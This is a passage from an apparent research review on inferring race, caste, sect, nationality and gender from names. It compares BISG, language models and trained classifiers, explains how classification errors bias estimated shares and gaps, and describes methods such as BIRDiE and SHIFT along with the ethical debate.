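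BISG with first and middle names is the fairer comparison, since the language models were also given full names. When Dasanaike ran each model with as little reasoning as it allows, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat this version of BISG in all four states. BISG may also have had an advantage, because its first-name and middle-name tables would already describe the populations in the test if they are the ones that Rosenman and colleagues compiled from southern voter files.

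A model can have similar overall accuracy in two states but differ widely between them on particular groups. In larger samples of 10,000 voters per state, Gemini 3.0 Flash was 83.8 percent accurate in Florida and 83.5 percent in North Carolina. But it recognised 72.8 percent of Asian voters in Florida and 84.5 percent in North Carolina, and 92.3 percent of Hispanic voters in Florida and 84.9 percent in North Carolina. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4 and BISG show the same pattern, so training the language models on text from across the web did not remove these differences. Asian voters evidently have less distinctive names in Florida than in North Carolina, and Hispanic voters more distinctive ones.

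Language models almost entirely avoided the loss of accuracy on rare surnames. Dasanaike pooled the Florida and North Carolina samples and sorted the voters by how common their surnames are in the 2010 census. For the 2,288 voters whose surnames the census does not list, BISG with surname and county was 42.9 percent accurate and Gemini was 86.5 percent accurate, slightly better than Gemini's 82.6 percent for the most common surnames.

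A model's version and settings can affect its score more than which state the voters are from. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73.2 percent across the four states with reasoning switched off. With reasoning set to high, it labelled 91 percent of the voters White and scored 33.0 percent, but the same change raised the score of Gemini 3.0 Flash by 1.8 points. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. When the request contained only the name and place, GPT-4o gave an unusable answer for 1,842 of 2,000 Florida voters.

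### Lebanese sects and Indian castes

Lebanon is a useful test because its voter file records each person's religious sect and is not readily available online. Dasanaike drew 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects and gave the models each voter's name and region. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the correct sect for 66.5 percent of them and GPT-4o, which came second, for 55.5 percent. Random guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of each sect that Gemini and two other models labelled correctly.

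| Sect | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.2 | 95.6 | 91.4 |
| Shia | 85.8 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| Sunni | 77.4 | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| Maronite | 72.6 | 63.6 | 75.0 |
| Druze | 55.4 | 49.6 | 25.8 |
| Greek Orthodox | 43.2 | 31.4 | 9.0 |
| Greek Catholic | 34.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

Armenian names are easy to recognise, but Greek Orthodox and Greek Catholic families often share names. To see how well the names could be classified, Dasanaike also built a version of BISG from the Lebanese voter file, leaving out each voter when predicting that voter's sect. This version is close to an in-domain baseline. Given the same regions as Gemini, it was right for about 63 percent of voters, so by this standard Gemini has no transfer loss. BISG did better with smaller districts instead of regions, mainly because the Druze and Greek Catholics are concentrated in particular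 places. A more flexible model trained on all 3.7 million records might also do better and reveal a loss.

The name of a category may also affect the results. Dasanaike's earlier paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, calls the Greek Catholics "Roman Catholic" in its tables and reports that Gemini labelled only 12.2 percent of them correctly. If the prompt used that name too, the low accuracy may be partly because the name refers to a different church.

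Dasanaike tested caste classification in India on 300 names from each of two sources, with 75 from each of four official categories. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 75.3 percent of the people in land records from Bihar and 57.7 percent of the village heads in Rajasthan. Accuracy differed most for Scheduled Castes, at 93.3 percent in Bihar and 56.0 percent in Rajasthan. In Bihar, surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh reveal a person's caste.

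In the October results, Gemini correctly labelled 68.0 percent of people from Scheduled Tribes in Bihar and 66.7 percent in Rajasthan, which did not reproduce the earlier paper's finding that they were easier to recognise in Rajasthan. With only 75 people in each group, a score near 67 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so the earlier 13-point difference may have been mostly chance.

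The other models did worse overall, and some hardly separated the categories. In Rajasthan, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly labelled 97.3 percent of Scheduled Tribe members but only 2.7 percent of people in the General category, so it must have put most people in the tribal group. Its overall accuracy there was 27.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

Disagreement between models was a warning sign of such failures that required no labels. Dasanaike measured how often pairs of three models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus) gave the same answer. They agreed on 84.9 percent of voters in South Carolina, 58.5 percent in Lebanon and 30.7 percent in Rajasthan, and their average accuracy was 70.8, 48.3 and 35.0 percent. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy because models can make the same mistake, and in South Carolina they agreed far more often than they were right.

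### Has the model seen the test data?

With an ordinary classifier, a tester can remove training names from the test set, but most language model developers do not publish their training text. That text may include North Carolina's voter file, which lists names and races and is free to download. A model could score well by recalling individual records, but it would then do worse on people whose records were not in its training text. Dasanaike and Pipal et al. tested for this in several ways.

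To test whether Haiku relied on memorised voter records, we can compare its accuracy on people who registered before and after its training data end in July 2025. Among the voters it labelled, it was right for 81.5 percent of the 675 who registered later and 82.6 percent of the others. These figures are lower than 89.3 percent because they include people outside the four main groups, whom it could not label correctly. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 5.0 points worse to 2.7 points better for the later registrants, so a large effect of memorised records is unlikely but a small one is possible. Dasanaike tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 400 voters in each group and found 81.8 percent accuracy for people who registered in 2025 and 84.5 percent for people who had registered by 2010, a difference that is also within sampling error.

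A second check compares states. Alabama charges about $37,000 for its voter file and South Carolina restricts bulk access, so neither file should have been available to the developers' web crawlers. Most models still beat standard BISG in both states, by about as much as in Florida and North Carolina. Gemini 3.8 Flash led by 13.8 points in Florida, 10.8 in North Carolina, 11.4 in Alabama and 12.2 in South Carolina.

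In a third check, Dasanaike made up people by combining voters' first and middle names with surnames shuffled within each racial group. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.0 to 84.5 percent in North Carolina and from 83.2 to 84.2 percent in Florida, which one would not expect if it relied on remembering people.

But shuffling also makes the names easier to classify. Suppose 20 percent of Asian voters have both a first name and a surname that sound White, perhaps through adoption or marriage, and the rest have distinctive names in both positions. Before the shuffle, 20 percent of the names give no hint that the voter is Asian. Afterwards, only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) give no hint. The improvement was largest for Asian voters, from 83.0 to 87.2 percent in North Carolina. Such a gain could hide a moderate loss from the model no longer being able to use memorised records, so the check is weaker than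 it looks.

Recall of specific people is a more serious concern for public figures. For 1,000 local officials in the United States, Gemini 3.0 Flash was 90.4 percent accurate when given the name and city and 81.4 percent when given the name alone. For voters, leaving out the county lowered its accuracy by only about one point. A city can help a model work out which Maria Lopez is meant if she appears in its training data, but a city may also predict race better than a county does. Dasanaike points out that Gemini's lead over BISG is smaller for officials than for voters, whereas recall should enlarge it. However, about 65 percent of the officials are White, and BISG does best on White people, so Gemini's lead would have shrunk in any case.

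The same doubt applies to a result from India. Gemini distinguished members of Scheduled Castes from members of Scheduled Tribes with 99.2 percent accuracy. But the 131 people were members of parliament from seats reserved for those groups, and the type of seat a member holds often appears in news reports and reference works.

These checks address only whether a model's score on a voter file comes from copies of that file in the training data and would disappear on a private list. They don't rule out that the models learned a great deal from their training text about which names go with which groups, and that knowledge is what makes them useful as classifiers.

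### Rare nationalities

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 mini with six trained models on 99 nationalities. GPT-4.1 mini was right for 75.9 percent of names with a simple request and 77.6 percent when asked to check its first answer. The best trained model, a linear classifier using runs of one to four letters, was right for 48.1 percent, even though the trained models had the advantage of being tested on held-out names from the same corpus as their 60,277 training names. Language models might still do badly on groups about which little has been written.

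Inoshita then divided the nationalities into three equal groups by their number of training names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Most common 33 | Middle 33 | Rarest 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, simple request | 79.4 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
| Linear letter model | 47.0 | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, pretrained on many languages | 48.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 |

The language model scored 6.9 points lower on the rarest nationalities than on the most common ones, while the linear model scored almost the same on both. Inoshita dropped the 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names and capped the others at 800, so the rarest groups in the test still had more than half as many names as the most common ones. The linear model's even scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on groups with a few dozen names, and the test leaves out the nationalities on which a language model is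 most likely to fail.

Memorized facts about these people may also have helped GPT-4.1 mini. The names appear to come from Wikipedia biographies, which state nationality and were almost certainly in the model's training data. Inoshita does not report testing the model on invented names or private records.

The language model's wrong answers are about as close to the truth as XLM-RoBERTa's, but there are fewer of them. Of its 1,831 wrong answers, 788 (43 percent) were in the right region, compared with 41 percent for XLM-RoBERTa. The paper also concludes that the language model's mistakes are milder because it names the right region in 86.2 percent of cases even when the nationality is wrong, but that figure includes the names whose nationality it got right. Some of the language model's errors also depend on how the categories are defined. It labelled 67 English people and 46 Welsh people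 British, and 60 Tamils Indian.

When Inoshita asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose one of 14 regions for each name, it was right 71.5 percent of the time, but converting its nationality answers into regions gives 86.2 percent. Conversion did not help XLM-RoBERTa, which scored 69.0 percent when trained on regions and 66.8 percent by conversion. The likely reason is that a trained model learns the researcher's boundaries, while a language model uses its own. For example, Inoshita apparently puts Mexico in North America and Cuba in Central America, but another reader might group the two together. A researcher who needs broad groups may therefore do better to ask a language model for narrow ones and merge the answers.

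## What the errors do to estimated shares and gaps

Researchers who classify names usually want to estimate a group's share of a population or the difference between two groups, and care little about any one person's label. Their estimates of shares and gaps can be badly wrong even when the classifier is accurate, though a mediocre classifier can still produce a good estimate of a gap.

### From error rates to a share

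The people whom a classifier labels female are the women it finds and the men it mislabels. Let s be the true share of women, r the classifier's recall for women (also called its sensitivity), and f the proportion of men it labels female. Then:

reported share of women = s × r + (1 − s) × f

If 20 percent of a population are women, a classifier that is right for 97 percent of each gender labels 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22 percent, of the population as women. A classifier that is right for 78 percent of each gender labels 0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 33 percent, as women. The CBSE-trained model's accuracy is close to the first figure on exam names and to the second on electoral rolls, so moving a model to a new corpus could raise the overcount from 2 points to 13.

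The overcount arises because there are four men to mislabel for every woman. In a population that is half female, both classifiers would report exactly 50 percent, so a check on a balanced corpus, such as the mothers and fathers of exam candidates, cannot reveal the problem. The errors also make changes in the share look smaller, because every difference is multiplied by r − f. If the share of women rose from 20 to 30 percent, the first classifier would report a rise of 9.4 points and the second a rise of 5.6.

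Vahini and colleagues did not correct for such errors when they classified the users of Koo. Of 4.06 million names, they counted 1.76 million as valid, and their model labelled 14.1 percent of these users female. The figure was 20.2 percent for the oldest 1 percent of accounts and 12.7 percent for the newest. (One sentence in the appendix reverses this trend, but the tables and the main text agree that the share fell.)

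The paper doesn't state which corpus the model was trained on, but the formula narrows the possibilities. A model that mislabelled 22 percent of men would report at least 22 percent women even on a network that had none, and the reported share on Koo was 14.1 percent. The CBSE model's accuracy on the rolls, if it was the same for both genders, therefore cannot be its accuracy on Koo. If the model was right for 97 percent of each gender, the true share of women was 11.8 percent, and if it was right for 92.5 percent, the true share was 7.7 percent. If it was right for 97 percent of men but only 78 percent of women, the true share was 14.8 percent. So the reported share could be almost double the true share or slightly below it.

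The fall over time is more credible than the level, because constant error rates would make the reported fall smaller than the real one. But the error rates may have changed if later users came from different regions. The figures also leave out the 57 percent of accounts without a valid name, so they are too low if women were more likely than men to have such accounts.

### Counting labels or adding up probabilities

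Race classifiers often have low recall for Black people, which lowers the estimated Black share. In Pipal and colleagues' North Carolina sample, 25 percent of voters are Black. Using surnames alone, WRU correctly labelled 16.6 percent of them and mislabelled 1.8 percent of the other voters as Black, so it estimated the Black share at 5.5 percent. The estimate from Haiku's labels was also too low, at 9.7 percent, largely because Haiku left three-quarters of the Black voters unlabelled.

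A common remedy is to add up probabilities instead of counting labels, so that a voter with a 30 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.3 of a Black voter. With pyethnicity's probabilities, this method put the Black share of the original sample at 24.7 percent, almost exactly right. Pipal and colleagues also reweighted the sample to match the state's voter file, which is 21.5 percent Black. There the same method gave 27.1 percent, while counting pyethnicity's labels gave 21.2 percent. Because pyethnicity's network was trained on racial groups of equal size, its probabilities probably suit the original sample, where the groups are closer in size, better than a state where 69 percent of voters are White.

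In most applications nobody knows the true share, so when two models disagree, there is no way to tell which is closer. Sood and Laohaprapanon estimated each group's share of the money given to American political campaigns, first with a model trained on census surnames and then with their Florida model, which uses full names. The table gives their estimates in percent.

| Group | Census model, 2000 | Florida model, 2000 | Census model, 2010 | Florida model, 2010 |
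|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.04 | 8.93 | 10.22 | 7.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.32 | 3.31 |
| Asian | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.74 | 2.28 |
| White | 83.49 | 85.84 | 82.71 | 86.49 |

For 2010, the census model attributes 29 percent more money to Black donors than the Florida model does. Both models' estimated shares are well below the 18.0 percent from Xie's network.

Sood and Laohaprapanon probably added up probabilities rather than counting labels, although they don't say so. On test data from the 2010 census, their surname model identified only 7 percent of Black people, so counting its labels would have given a Black share of about 7 percent even if every donor had been Black. When a name carries little information, a model's probabilities stay close to the average of its source corpus, which was 12.4 percent Black for the 2010 census data. Since Black and White Americans share many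 surnames, this would pull the census estimate towards 12.4 percent. The Florida model also uses first names, so its probabilities can move further from its own average of about 14 percent. If the true Black share was below both averages, both estimates are too high, and the census one is probably further off. But the models differ in both corpus and input, so comparing their estimates can't separate the effects of the two.

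Both models show the Black share of the money falling between 2000 and 2010, by 0.8 points in one and 1.0 in the other. The Hispanic share grew by a third under the census model and hardly at all under the Florida model. Sood and Laohaprapanon trained separate census models for 2000 and 2010, and the Hispanic share of the census data rose from 12.8 to 16.5 percent in between. Some of the apparent growth in Hispanic giving may therefore come from the change of model.

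### Why gaps shrink

Errors also distort comparisons between groups. Pipal and colleagues linked their sample to party registration and found that 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. They then recalculated the gap using each classifier's labels instead of the voters' own answers.

Pyethnicity's error rates show what goes wrong. Leaving aside the other groups, about 87 percent of the people it labelled Black were Black, and about 72 percent of those it labelled White were White. Each labelled group is a mixture, so its share of Democrats lies between the true shares. If the errors are unrelated to party, the gap shrinks to:

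52.9 × (0.87 + 0.72 − 1) ≈ 31 points

Pipal and colleagues measured a gap of 27.2 points with pyethnicity's labels, lower still partly because the program also labelled some Hispanic, Asian and multiracial voters White or Black. The two proportions in the formula are precisions, which depend on the mix of groups in a population, so the same classifier will shrink the same gap by different amounts where that mix differs.

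Every classifier's labels understated the registration gap, by 36 percent (Haiku) to 65 percent (Qwen). Weighting each voter by probabilities had helped with shares, but it understated the gap even more, by 58 to 81 percent.

An invented example shows why weighting does so badly. Suppose that 80 percent of Black voters and 20 percent of White voters in a county are Democrats. Suppose also that the county has equal numbers of voters named Smith, 30 percent of whom are Black, and Washington, 90 percent of whom are Black. Then 38 percent of the Smiths and 74 percent of the Washingtons are Democrats.

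| Method | Black voters who are Democrats (%) | White voters who are Democrats (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Label each name with its most likely race | 74 | 38 | 36 |
| Weight each voter by probability | 65 | 42.5 | 22.5 |

Weighting treats every Smith as 30 percent Black, regardless of party. But Smiths who are Democrats are much more likely to be Black than other Smiths. Weighting therefore counts many Black Democrats in the White group, and many White voters of other parties in the Black group.

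### Estimating race and outcome together

The example also contains the solution. If b and w are the unknown shares of Democrats among Black and White voters, the two surnames give two equations:

0.3b + 0.7w = 38

0.9b + 0.1w = 74

Their only solution is b = 80 and w = 20, the true values. Finding it requires only the racial make-up of each surname and the share of its bearers who are Democrats, not the race of any individual.

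McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, turned this idea into a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). Real data have thousands of surnames with few bearers each, and solving the equations directly can produce impossible shares, such as a negative one. BIRDiE instead fits a joint model of race and outcome by repeating two steps:

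1. Update each person's race probabilities with the outcome. The probability of race r is proportional to the BISG probability of r times the current estimate of how common the person's outcome is in group r.
2. Recalculate how common each outcome is in each group, weighting people by the updated probabilities.

In the example, the process starts from the weighted estimates of 65 and 42.5 percent and settles at 80 and 20 percent. At those values, a Smith who is a Democrat has a 63 percent probability of being Black, compared with 10 percent for any other Smith.

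Weighting assumes that, among people with the same surname and place, race makes no difference to the outcome, so that Black and White Smiths in a county are equally likely to be Democrats. BIRDiE instead assumes that, among people of the same race and place, surname makes no difference, so that White Smiths are as likely to be Democrats as White Washingtons. For party registration, BIRDiE's assumption is far more plausible. McCartan and colleagues point out that weighting's assumption can be better when a manager reads job applications on paper, because the applicant's race can affect the decision only through what the manager sees, such as the name and address. BIRDiE's assumption also fails if campaigns choose whom to contact by surname, or if the outcome varies by national origin within a broad category such as Asian.

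McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. Weighting produced an estimate of 24.1 points, labels 32.5, and BIRDiE 48.5. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, BIRDiE came closer, with an estimate of 54.1 points against a true gap of 52.9.

Pipal and colleagues obtained that result using BISG with surname and county, which labeled only 70.7 percent of voters correctly. With surnames alone, BISG labeled 63.5 percent correctly, and BIRDiE still came within 3 points of the true gap, though it underestimated the Black share by 9.6 points. McCartan and colleagues likewise found that using more precise addresses raised BISG's accuracy from 76.2 to 79.6 percent but improved the estimates only slightly. BIRDiE needs calibrated probabilities, which means, for example,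 that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent probability of being Black should be Black.

Estimates can get worse even when labels get more accurate. When Pipal and colleagues updated the BISG probabilities with Gemini's answers, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 79.4 percent, but BIRDiE's estimate of the registration gap went from 2.0 points too large to 5.4 points too small. The difference in the size of these errors is within sampling error, but it has a plausible cause. Gemini and BISG both use the surname, so the update counts that evidence twice and makes the probabilities over-confident.

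### Missing labels and the age gap

Missing labels can also bias a gap. In the North Carolina sample, for example, White voters are 54.4 years old on average and Black voters are 50.1, a gap of 4.3 years. The gap estimated from Haiku's labels is 10.3 years, the largest error of any method on this measure.

Pipal and colleagues divided the error in the age gap into two parts. They first calculated the gap among only the voters Haiku had labelled, using the voters' own answers about race, and got 8.7 years. This is 4.4 years too large, entirely because of which voters Haiku left out. The other 1.6 years of error come from wrong labels. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, so the Black voters it labelled were unusually young. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctively Black first names may be more common in younger generations. Giving the remaining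 Black voters more weight would not help, because the missing voters differ from them in age.

A method that works for one outcome can fail for another in the same sample. Using pyethnicity's labels for the voters Haiku had skipped brought the estimated age gap to 4.2 years, almost exactly right. But the same combination understated the registration gap by 26.2 points, compared with 19.1 for Haiku alone.

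### Outcomes tied to place

BISG's errors also depend on where people live. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2023) found that BISG is most likely to mislabel minority members as White if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. For example, it will usually label a Black voter called Smith in a mostly White suburb as White.

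Dasanaike found the same pattern in 2026. Among Black voters in North Carolina, each extra $10,000 of median income in the postal area raised the odds that BISG would label the voter White by about 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for Gemini 3.0 Flash. For Hispanic voters, Gemini was no better than BISG, because Hispanic voters whose names resemble White ones tend to live in wealthier areas.

Dasanaike then measured how these errors affect estimated gaps in three outcomes: voting in at least half of recent general elections, living in a postal area with above-median income, and being a registered Democrat. The table shows the average error, in points, in the estimated gap between White voters and each of three minority groups in Florida and North Carolina.

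| Method | Frequent voting | Higher-income area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini's labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

BIRDiE removed most of the error for party registration but hardly any for neighbourhood income. In Florida, Black voters were 28.6 points less likely than White voters to live in a higher-income area. BISG estimated the gap at 12.4 points, Gemini at 24.1 and BIRDiE at 40.0. For Hispanic voters in Florida, BIRDiE underestimated the gap, at 0.8 points when the true figure was 3.5.

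The overshoot comes from leaving geography out of the outcome model. Dasanaike ran BIRDiE in its simplest form, which assumes that people of the same race have the same chance of the outcome wherever they live. Consider two counties of equal size and a classifier that knows only the county. In the first, 10 percent of residents are Black, and 50 percent of Black and 60 percent of White residents live in higher-income areas. In the second, half the residents are Black, and the figures are 30 and 40 percent. Across both counties the true gap is about 20 points. The overall rates are 59 percent in the first county and 35 percent in the second, so the equations are:

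0.1b + 0.9w = 59

0.5b + 0.5w = 35

The solution is b = 5 and w = 65, a gap of 60 points. White residents are poorer in the second county too, but the method attributes the whole difference between the counties to race. Weighting underestimates the gap here, at about 11 points. In practice, surnames reduce the overestimate because they provide variation in race within each county.

McCartan and colleagues had warned about the simple form and recommend letting the outcome rates vary by place, with each place's estimates pulled towards the overall average. This requires enough people per place. Half of the counties in Pipal and colleagues' sample had fewer than 79 voters, and with surname-only probabilities, estimating separate rates for each county changed the error in the registration gap from a 2.9-point overstatement to a 12-point understatement. With probabilities based on census tracts,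 every version was within 2.3 points of the true gap. Pipal and colleagues therefore suggest running several versions and treating wide disagreement as a warning, which requires no labels. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) instead proposes basing the race probabilities on surnames alone, without geography, though this makes the estimates noisier.

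Ordinary confidence intervals do not show when an estimated gap is biased. Dasanaike drew each person's race 500 times from the probabilities of a classifier trained on Gemini's labels and calculated intervals from the variation between the draws. The intervals contained the true gap in only 5 of 18 comparisons, and in none of the 6 for party registration. They reflected the classifier's uncertainty about each person but not its systematic errors.

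### Whether to infer identity from names at all

Some critics object to the whole practice, however accurate the classifier. Pipal and colleagues acknowledge that every tool assigns categories to people who did not choose them. ADR UK's *Who gets to define ethnicity?*, an essay about official records, argues for letting people report their own ethnicity because they know more about their identity than an outsider does and have more authority over it. The argument applies at least as strongly to classification by name, since names usually come from parents or marriage. Vahini and colleagues also warn that a program that measures discrimination against a group can equally be used to pick out its members for discrimination.

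Defenders reply that the purpose is to learn about groups, and that refusing to infer race can leave discrimination unmeasured. McCartan and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits collecting racial information while requiring fair treatment by race. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't collect taxpayers' race either. McCartan and colleagues applied BIRDiE to its records and found that far fewer Black and Hispanic filers than White and Asian ones claimed the mortgage interest deduction, and that differences in home ownership alone did not explain the gap. The estimate required no individual labels, and the voter tests show that such estimates can be close to the truth even when a third of the individual labels would be wrong.

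This is a good answer to the complaint that names are unreliable evidence about individuals, provided that nobody uses the individual probabilities for anything else. BIRDiE raises the probability that someone named Smith is Black from 30 to 63 percent because the person is a Democrat. That improves the estimate for the group, but using it to judge one person would mean guessing their race from their politics.

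The reply is weaker against the complaint about consent, since the taxpayers did not agree to the analysis. It also does not help people whom the categories leave out. In the North Carolina sample, 2,000 voters described themselves as American Indian, multiracial or of another race, and WRU, using only surnames, labelled 67 percent of them White. An estimator cannot measure a gap for American Indian voters if its categories combine them with everyone else in "other".

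The reply also depends on an estimator validated against known identities. Pipal and colleagues know of none for gender or for names from outside the United States, and they argue that inferring identity is harder to justify when the labels go into estimators that distort the result. By that standard, the Koo figures are less justified than the tax study, because they rest on individual labels with unknown error rates.

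## Finding the cause of a loss and reducing it

When a classifier does worse on a new corpus, the remedy depends on the cause. More training names help with unfamiliar names, but not with names like Andrea, whose usual gender varies by country. A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and rescoring the model each time.

### Six steps and an example

Suppose a developer trains a gender classifier on 20,000 people from a national birth register. It is 95 percent accurate on held-out people from the register and 78 percent accurate on 11,000 people in an international company's staff directory. A baseline model of the same kind, trained on 80,000 other people in the directory, is 92 percent accurate on the same 11,000. The register model's accuracy drops 17 points between the two datasets, of which 3 reflect harder names in the directory (95 minus 92) and 14 are transfer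 loss (92 minus 78).

The first step is to remove from the test data anyone who is also in the training data. Of the 11,000 staff, 1,000 are in the register's training sample, and the register model labels 980 of them correctly. Without them, its score falls to 76 while the directory model's stays at 92, so the loss grows from 14 points to 16. The tester keeps other staff whose names occur in the training data and scores them separately in the fourth step.

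The second step is to equalise the training sizes. The directory model scores 90 when trained on a random 20,000 of its 80,000 people. This reduces the transfer loss by 2 points, to 14, so those 2 points came from the register sample's smaller size.

Next, the tester puts names and categories in one format. Some of the company's offices write the surname first, so the register model has been reading surnames as given names. After the tester reorders these names and retrains the directory model, the register model scores 79 and the directory model 91, a loss of 12. Without this step, the difference in name order would look like covariate shift, because surnames would count as unfamiliar given names. Both corpora use the categories male and female, but in a test of race, the tester would also merge categories until the two lists matched.

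The fourth step isolates covariate shift by scoring names found in both corpora separately from names found only in the target corpus. The table shows how many of the remaining 10,000 people each model labels correctly.

| People in the directory | Number | Register model | Directory model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name also in the register sample | 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,700 | 300 |
| Name only in the directory | 4,000 | 2,500 | 3,400 | 900 |

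Names missing from the register account for 9 of the 12 points lost. Some of those 9 points could still come from concept shift at the level of letters, since a final "a" is common in Italian men's names such as Luca and Nicola. The tester cannot check this name by name, because the register has no labels for the missing names.

In the fifth step, the tester looks for concept shift by comparing the two corpora's labels for the shared names. Among the 6,000 people, 300 have names like Andrea, which are 95 percent female in the register and 10 percent female in the directory. The register model is right for 30 of them and the directory model for 270, a difference of 2.4 points. Another 200 people have names that are 55 percent female in the register and 45 percent female in the directory. This comparison needs names with several bearers in each corpus, because a single wrong label can reverse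 the majority for a rare name.

The last step tests for label shift by reweighting the model's probabilities to the target's group shares, with the formula given earlier. The register is half female and the directory 40 percent female. For the near-even names, the correction lowers the probability of being female from 55 percent to 45 percent, which matches the share of women with those names in the directory, so label shift fully explains the loss on them. The correction lowers a 95 percent probability only to 93, so label shift cannot explain the result for Andrea. The correction changes the labels of 1,000 people from female to male, 200 with shared names and 800 with new ones. Of these people, 550 are men and 450 are women, so 100 more labels are right, a gain of 1 point in overall accuracy.

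| Cause | Step that isolates it | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller training sample | Equalising sizes | 2.0 |
| Surname written first | Using one format | 2.0 |
| Names missing from the register (covariate shift) | Scoring new names separately | 8.2 |
| Names with opposite genders (concept shift) | Comparing labels | 2.4 |
| Fewer women (label shift) | Reweighting | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | | 0.4 |
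| Total | | 16.0 |

Reweighting recovered 0.8 of the 9 points attributed to missing names, leaving 8.2. Because causes overlap in this way, taking the steps in a different order would divide the loss somewhat differently. However, removing people who appear in both the training and test data has to come early, because a classifier that has memorised them will show a smaller loss. Fixing the format also has to come early, because a surname in the wrong place would count as a missing name.

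*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* offers a more general way to separate covariate from concept shift. It compares the two corpora on a shared distribution that weights each name in proportion to p × q ÷ (p + q), where p and q are the name's frequencies in the source and the target. A name with a frequency of 1 percent in one and 3 percent in the other has a weight of 0.75, and a name absent from either has a weight of 0. The method then divides the drop in performance into three parts. If the target has more of the names that were already hard to classify, the developer can give those names more weight in training. If the link between shared names and gender or ethnicity differs in the target, the developer needs labels from the target or an additional input. If the errors are on names that are rare or missing in the source, the developer should collect more of those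 names.

### Formal tests for subgroups

An average loss can be small even when one group of people suffers a large one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present a framework called SHIFT that tests for such groups. It divides the change in a model's error rate between a source and a target into two terms:

change = [E_T(e_S) − E_S(e_S)] + E_T(e_T − e_S)

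Here e_S and e_T are the model's source and target error rates for people with given characteristics (here, a given name), and E_S and E_T are averages over the people in the source and the target. The first term is covariate shift, and the second is concept shift, which the framework calls outcome shift. The register model labels everyone called Andrea female, so its error rate for that name is 5 percent in the register and 90 percent in the directory, an outcome shift of 85 points.

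The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding, as a share of the population, and the largest loss to tolerate. For each kind of shift, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no subgroup of at least that size has a loss above that limit. It uses part of the data to find the subgroup that looks worst and the rest to test whether that subgroup's loss is real, since the worst of many groups will always look bad by chance. If the test finds a loss, SHIFT searches in a second round for a few variables that could explain it.

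Singh and colleagues used SHIFT to look for why a model that predicts who has public health insurance lost accuracy when it was trained on census data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUC to 0.748 instead. Retraining for everyone also made predictions worse for some people, though the estimates for those small groups are imprecise.

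In a second case, a model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy at another hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After the researchers corrected this, the test no longer found a significant covariate shift. This resembles the invented example, where reordering surnames removed part of the loss.

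None of these tests involved names, which would pose some difficulties for SHIFT. Its first round can work on text embeddings, but its second needs interpretable variables, such as region or name length. SHIFT has no separate category for label shift, which changes both terms of the formula, so a tester would need to correct for group shares first. It can also miss real losses. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a real outcome shift in 56 percent of samples and a real covariate shift in 94 percent.

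### Pooling corpora

Pooling several corpora is a natural remedy for covariate shift because each corpus contains names the others lack. The consensus table built from 36 sources covered far more people than American birth records alone. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) uses it to label 2.9 million Twitter users.

Pooling corpora does not fix concept shift, because the largest corpus determines the label. Suppose an American corpus has 95,000 women and 5,000 men called Andrea, and an Italian one has 200 women and 9,800 men. In the pooled corpus, 87 percent of Andreas are women, so a model trained on it will mislabel the Italian men, as would a model trained only on the American corpus. Giving the two corpora equal weight would leave the name almost evenly split between women and men.

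*Researcher Population Pyramids* instead builds separate classifiers for individual countries, using the names of 69 million executives. A country normally needs at least 3,150 people of each gender, with 450 for testing, 450 for tuning and 2,250 for training. The study lowers this minimum to 900 for countries in the Arab League, presumably so that they can share training names. Pooling names within a region makes sense if the countries share naming habits, which the tester can check by seeing whether the same names have the same labels in each country.

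### Adding place and surname

Adding a person's location can help with concept shift because the model can then label the same name differently in different places. Location also carries information about each group's share of the local population. When Vahini and colleagues added a candidate's state to the name, the accuracy of their caste classifier, a multilingual version of BERT called mBERT, rose from 73.05 to 74.61 percent, removing about 6 percent of its errors. This was an in-domain test, so it does not show that adding the state would reduce a transfer loss.

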